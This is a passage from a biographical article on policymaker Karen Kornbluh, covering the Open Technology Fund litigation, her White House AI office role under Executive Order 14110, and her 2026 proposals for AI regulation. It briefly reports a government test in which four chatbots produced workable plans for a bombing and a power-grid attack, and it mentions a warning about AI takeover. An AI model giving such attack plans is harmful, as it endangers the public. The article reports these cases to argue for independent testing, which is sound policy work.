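Howell held that the firewall stopped Pack from running the newsrooms day to day, such as by telling a broadcaster which stories to cover, but not from choosing directors. The law expressly mentioned boards with federal officials on them, and she doubted that capping the number of officials would protect anyone, since a chief executive could appoint equally loyal outsiders. She also found no irreparable harm to Kornbluh and the other individuals, because a court could give them their seats back if they won. She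 was uneasy about the result, but said the remedy for a misguided appointment lay at the ballot box.

Pack named an acting chief executive of the fund on 3 July, but the original directors refused to recognise the appointment. USAGM staff tried repeatedly to get into the fund's offices. On 10 July Kornbluh and four other directors met and resolved that Pack's dismissals had no effect. The District of Columbia's attorney general, who oversees nonprofits incorporated there, filed a separate suit on 20 July to determine which board was legitimate.

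The next day, in *Open Technology Fund v. Pack* (2020), three D.C. Circuit judges granted the relief Howell had refused, barring the government from removing or replacing the fund's officers and directors until the appeal was over. The judges agreed with Howell about the statute but not about the bylaws, which they thought only referred to whatever powers the statute contained. They also found irreparable harm, because the fund's partners, many of them working against repressive governments, had begun to fear for their safety, and two rival boards were claiming to run the organization.

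The appeals court had the better reading of the bylaws, since a promise to follow a law doesn't normally add powers that the law leaves out. But its two-page order does not discuss Howell's argument from the grant agreement, which was the best one available to Pack. The judges also did not address the argument that EFF, Human Rights Watch and other groups had made to the court, that the takeover violated the fund's First Amendment freedom of association.

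The injunction protected only the Open Technology Fund. The statute allowed Pack to dismiss the directors of the three broadcasters, so his appointees stayed in control there, and Kornbluh recovered only one of her four seats.

### How the dispute ended

The fund kept its board but still did not get its money. Sewell (2021), in *Trump's War on the U.S. Agency for Global Media*, reports that USAGM demanded large quantities of records from the fund, at first within 48 hours, and in August accused it of breaking its grant agreement. On 20 August news broke that the fund was suing over nearly $20 million that Congress had approved and Pack was withholding.

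Pack argued that the fund was mismanaged, and he revived a rival internet-freedom office inside the agency. Schifrin pointed to another possible motive in a PBS television report, *How a fight over anti-censorship funding became a symbol of Trump administration turmoil*. Some of Pack's allies supported UltraSurf, a tool for getting around Chinese censorship, but its makers had refused to let the fund vet it. Pack signed a contract worth up to $2 million for the tool that November.

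By September Kornbluh had succeeded Kenneth Weinstein as chair of the fund's board. She appeared in that role on the witness list for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 24 September, which Pack did not attend.

In the local case, D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Open Technology Fund*, Judge Shana Frost Matini ruled on 14 October 2020 that Pack had not been authorized to remove the directors and that the original board was the valid one. She found that under the bylaws only the board could remove a director, for cause, by a two-thirds vote at a meeting with ten days' notice. The attorney general's office told VOA that the ruling was a "solid precedent". That seems too strong, because nobody had opposed the motion. The fund was the defendant but wanted the attorney general to win, and Pack was not a party.

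Kornbluh welcomed the decision but said the fund still urgently needed the money for its work in Belarus, Hong Kong, Iran and elsewhere. The federal appeals court had heard arguments on 2 October, when two judges sounded sceptical of the government's case, according to Law360's *Open Technology Fund, et al v. Michael Pack* (2020). In December Pack proposed cutting off all the fund's federal money.

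Political events then overtook the lawsuit. On 1 January 2021 Congress amended the broadcasting law, which now names the fund. The U.S. Code section *Open Technology Fund* provides for annual grants to it. Under the current section on grantees' leadership, the head of USAGM can name the fund's chief executive only with the agreement of the fund's board. Pack resigned on 20 January at President Biden's request, and the fund received the frozen money in February.

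The fund remained vulnerable despite the amendments. USAGM terminated its grant in a later dispute, and a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the termination was unlawful and that the fund was owed $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

### Chair of Radio Free Europe and the Open Technology Fund

Pack and his directors had drafted contract terms meant to keep the boards he appointed at Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia in place for at least two years, but senior staff at the two networks delayed the terms. Kelu Chao, who replaced him as acting chief executive, dismissed the boards of all three broadcasters within days of taking over.

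She gave the seats to Kornbluh, Crocker and Kempner, three of the plaintiffs from 2020, and made Kornbluh chair, as USAGM announced in *United States Agency for Global Media replaces leadership at its other networks* (2021). Kornbluh became chair of Radio Free Europe on 24 January 2021 through the same kind of wholesale replacement that had removed her from its board seven months earlier. Pack had filled most of the seats with serving officials, but none of the three new directors held a government job.

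It is less clear when she left the two boards. The German Marshall Fund still says that she "chairs" both, on a page that calls her a former fellow, but Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh* puts both posts in the past tense. Radio Free Europe's current list of directors does not include her. Its website says that the law bars government employees from its board, so she had presumably given up that chair by the time she joined the Biden White House.

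## The White House AI office and work since 2025

Kornbluh joined the Biden White House in 2024 as principal deputy US chief technology officer and director of the National AI Initiative Office, which her biographies call the National Artificial Intelligence Office. Both jobs were in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Biden never appointed a chief technology officer, so the principal deputy led OSTP's technology team.

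The AI office opened during Donald Trump's first term. Lynne Parker directed it until 2022, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the office coordinates AI research, development and planning across the federal government, and under Biden it also coordinated AI policy more widely. It is not a regulator and cannot fine companies, and agencies control their own budgets and rules. Its director can bring officials together, compare their plans and follow up on late work.

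### About six months in the job

According to her biographies, Kornbluh served until January 2025, when Biden left office, but they give no starting date. Her predecessor was Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. OSTP (2023) listed Mulligan as principal deputy in October 2023, and she still used the title in a White House post of 14 June 2024 on hiring AI specialists. Kornbluh therefore started after mid-June 2024, probably by the end of July, and held the job for about six months.

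A page on the archived Biden White House website seems to contradict this. The archive preserves the site as it stood when Biden left office, yet the page still names Mulligan as both principal deputy and director of the AI office. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated it. Axios (2025) reported in April 2025 that Kornbluh had most recently held both posts, although it was relaying an announcement by her new employer. The agreement among her biographies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because speakers often write their own, and the Milken Institute notes that it does not verify those it publishes for its events.

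### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies in using their existing powers but cannot give them new powers over companies. At 110 pages, the order was the longest in history, according to Cameron Kerry in a Brookings collection marking its first anniversary.

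Many of its instructions gave an official a task and a deadline counted from the day of signing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for example, had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their own use of AI, and it issued the guidance in March 2024. The guidance set minimum safeguards for systems that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software for screening job applicants or identifying criminal suspects. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions. If a system could affect people's rights, they also had to check whether it treated demographic groups differently and reduce any differences they found.

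OSTP's own assignment concerned custom DNA, which laboratories can order from commercial suppliers. The government worried that someone with help from AI might order parts of a dangerous virus. OSTP wrote a framework under which suppliers check the genetic sequences in an order and the customer who placed it. From 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

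In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year. Courtney Radsch, another contributor to the Brookings collection, put the number at 150. Neither figure measures Kornbluh's work. Kerry described deadlines of up to 270 days, and the 270th day was 26 July 2024, so agencies must have finished most of the actions before she arrived or within a few weeks afterward.

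| Date | Work under the order | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First mandatory reports from developers of the most powerful models | Commerce Department |
| March 2024 | Guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB |
| April 2024 | Framework for screening DNA orders | OSTP |
| Mid-2024 | Kornbluh replaces Mulligan | |
| August 2024 | Agreements to test two developers' models before release | AI Safety Institute, part of Commerce |
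| September 2024 | Proposed rule requiring quarterly reports from developers | Commerce Department |
| October 2024 | Guidance on buying AI | OMB |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | National Security Council, with defence and intelligence agencies |

Other officials were in charge of all the later items in the table. Sullivan (2024) thanked colleagues at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies when he presented the security memorandum in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*. Credit for the order itself also belongs to others. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser, a "driving force" behind it.

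For roughly the last six months of the order, which lasted less than fifteen, Kornbluh ran the office that coordinated AI policy. Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, states in its biography of her that she "led implementation" of the order, which is too broad. During her tenure, agencies faced an important deadline of 1 December 2024 to comply with OMB's guidance on their own AI systems. Her biographies do not describe what she did about it.

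Finishing the tasks on time was also only a first step, because many of them only required publishing a report or a set of rules. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist writing in the Brookings collection, pointed out that agencies could obtain waivers from OMB's guidance or interpret it narrowly. She gave the example of the Justice Department, which listed four uses of AI in 2023 under an earlier Trump order that required agencies to list them. None of the four was facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively. Nicol Turner Lee, of Brookings, thought the newer order needed to be backed by legislation to protect civil rights consistently.

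### What happened to the order

Congress did not pass that legislation, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required a new national plan, which OSTP published on 23 July as the AI Action Plan, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

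Some of the work outlasted the order. In April 2025 OMB replaced its two sets of guidance on using and buying AI, but it required safeguards for high-impact systems and kept the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed. The AI Safety Institute also survived, though the administration has renamed it twice. Commerce, however, had not finalized the proposed rule on quarterly reports when Biden left office.

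The Commerce Department carried out a large part of the order, but none of Kornbluh's biographies lists a post there. She worked for the Senate Commerce Committee early in her career and now sits on the Maryland Economic Commission, a state body, but neither is part of the department.

### Human rights and the sale of AI abroad

By April 2025 Kornbluh was a visiting fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. She also became senior adviser for emerging technology at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, and an adjunct professor at Columbia, where she teaches a course on AI policy. Silicon Flatirons also lists a fellowship at MIT, which is not in her Columbia or Milken biographies.

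That September she and Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president, published *AI must not ignore human rights* (Givens and Kornbluh, 2025) through Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers. They objected to the assumption that American AI is good for democracy simply because it is American. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Congress in May that he wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". Givens and Kornbluh answered that no technology protects rights by default, and that neither Trump's AI Action Plan nor the data-centre deals he had announced in the Persian Gulf mentioned human rights.

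The Gulf deals were their main example. The United States had approved transfers of advanced chips to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and a state-backed Saudi company had signed agreements worth billions of dollars with American firms. The Emirates had used spyware against journalists and dissidents. Givens and Kornbluh warned that a government could use AI to assemble scattered information about a dissident, watch people in real time and control what a model tells its users.

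Givens and Kornbluh argued that suitable standards already exist but that AI companies act as if those standards don't apply to them. Large companies in other industries assess a new system's effect on human rights before they buy or deploy it, write protections against misuse into contracts and offer a remedy to people they harm. The article cites the United Nations' guiding principles for business, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the Global Network Initiative, which regularly assesses how its members protect privacy and free expression. The article discloses that CDT helped found the initiative. Givens and Kornbluh also wanted the US government to use other countries' demand for American technology as leverage.

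The article overstates the force of these standards by describing the UN principles and the OECD guidelines as requiring companies to act. Neither is legally binding on companies. Governments that sign up to the OECD guidelines must set up an office to hear complaints, but that office cannot order a company to do anything. Kornbluh knew this kind of instrument well, as she was ambassador to the OECD when it added a chapter on human rights to the guidelines in 2011.

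The article includes the best objection to their position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained in a leaked memo why the company would accept investment from Gulf states after suggesting that it would not. He argued that a company can consistently support a ban on something and still do it reluctantly if the ban fails and everyone else goes ahead. Givens and Kornbluh saw this as a race to the bottom. But his argument is a real problem for voluntary standards, since a company that turns down a deal on principle may just lose it to a competitor. It has less force against conditions on chip exports, which would apply to every American supplier. Those conditions could be undermined if the buyer could get what it needs from China instead, which Givens and Kornbluh do not address.

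### The AI Accountability Project

In November 2026 Kornbluh started a newsletter, the *AI Accountability Project*. In its opening post, *Democracy should have the keys* (2026), she argued that the public should treat AI as a question about who holds power in the economy. She wrote that a handful of companies control the chips, data centres and models, and that their interests differ from the public's. She used the term "tech exceptionalism" for a company's claim to be so new that old rules don't apply to it. Her examples were Uber saying that it did not employ drivers, Airbnb that it was not a hotel, and online platforms that they were not publishers. Including platforms in this criticism was a marked change from 2010, when she warned against making them police what their users post.

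She set out her proposals on 30 November in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). She wants:

- duties written into law, such as reporting safety incidents and keeping a working off switch for the most powerful models;
- proof from the developer, checked by independent testers, that a model meets safety standards;
- standards written by technical and national security experts to a deadline, with stricter safeguards for more hazardous models;
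- an expert regulator with its own source of funding, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
- enforcement by citizens and state attorneys general through the courts;
- liability for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen.

Most of these proposals come from other people's bills and plans, including those of Senator Mark Kelly, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California. Kornbluh's own contribution is mainly an argument about how to write the law. Congress used to pass vague statutes and let independent agencies interpret them. The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to those interpretations and has let the president fire the heads of most such agencies at will. She therefore wants Congress to give the regulator specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if it misses a deadline, as Congress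 did for hazardous waste. Agencies met the deadlines in Biden's executive order, but his successor could cancel the order without Congress.

Kornbluh's evidence that voluntary safeguards have failed is uneven. The most useful evidence is a test in which Government Accountability Office investigators got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. She also relies on warnings from inside the industry, including one from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, about the risk of an AI takeover within a year. Barrett (2026) had argued in September, in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, that people should not take apocalyptic talk from technology executives at face value, because it distracts from the executives' own responsibility. That argument is a reason to be careful with such warnings, but the bombing plans would justify independent testing even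 if nobody feared a takeover.

The part of her plan most open to challenge is approval before release. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission point out that it went more than thirty years, until 2012, without approving construction of a new reactor. People blame a regulator for accidents it allowed, but few notice the benefits it delayed, so it always has a reason to ask for another test. In AI, such delays could keep better medical or security tools from people who need them. Testing costs would also burden small developers most, and they might leave the market to the few companies Kornbluh wants to restrain.

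The nuclear comparison is less damaging than it looks, because rising costs and slower growth in demand had led utilities to stop ordering reactors. Some of the measures she cites would also cover only the largest developers. But the worry about delay is sound. Her default rules would keep the regulator from putting off its rules, but she proposes no time limit for a decision on a particular model. A law on these lines would need one, because developers now replace their models every few months.
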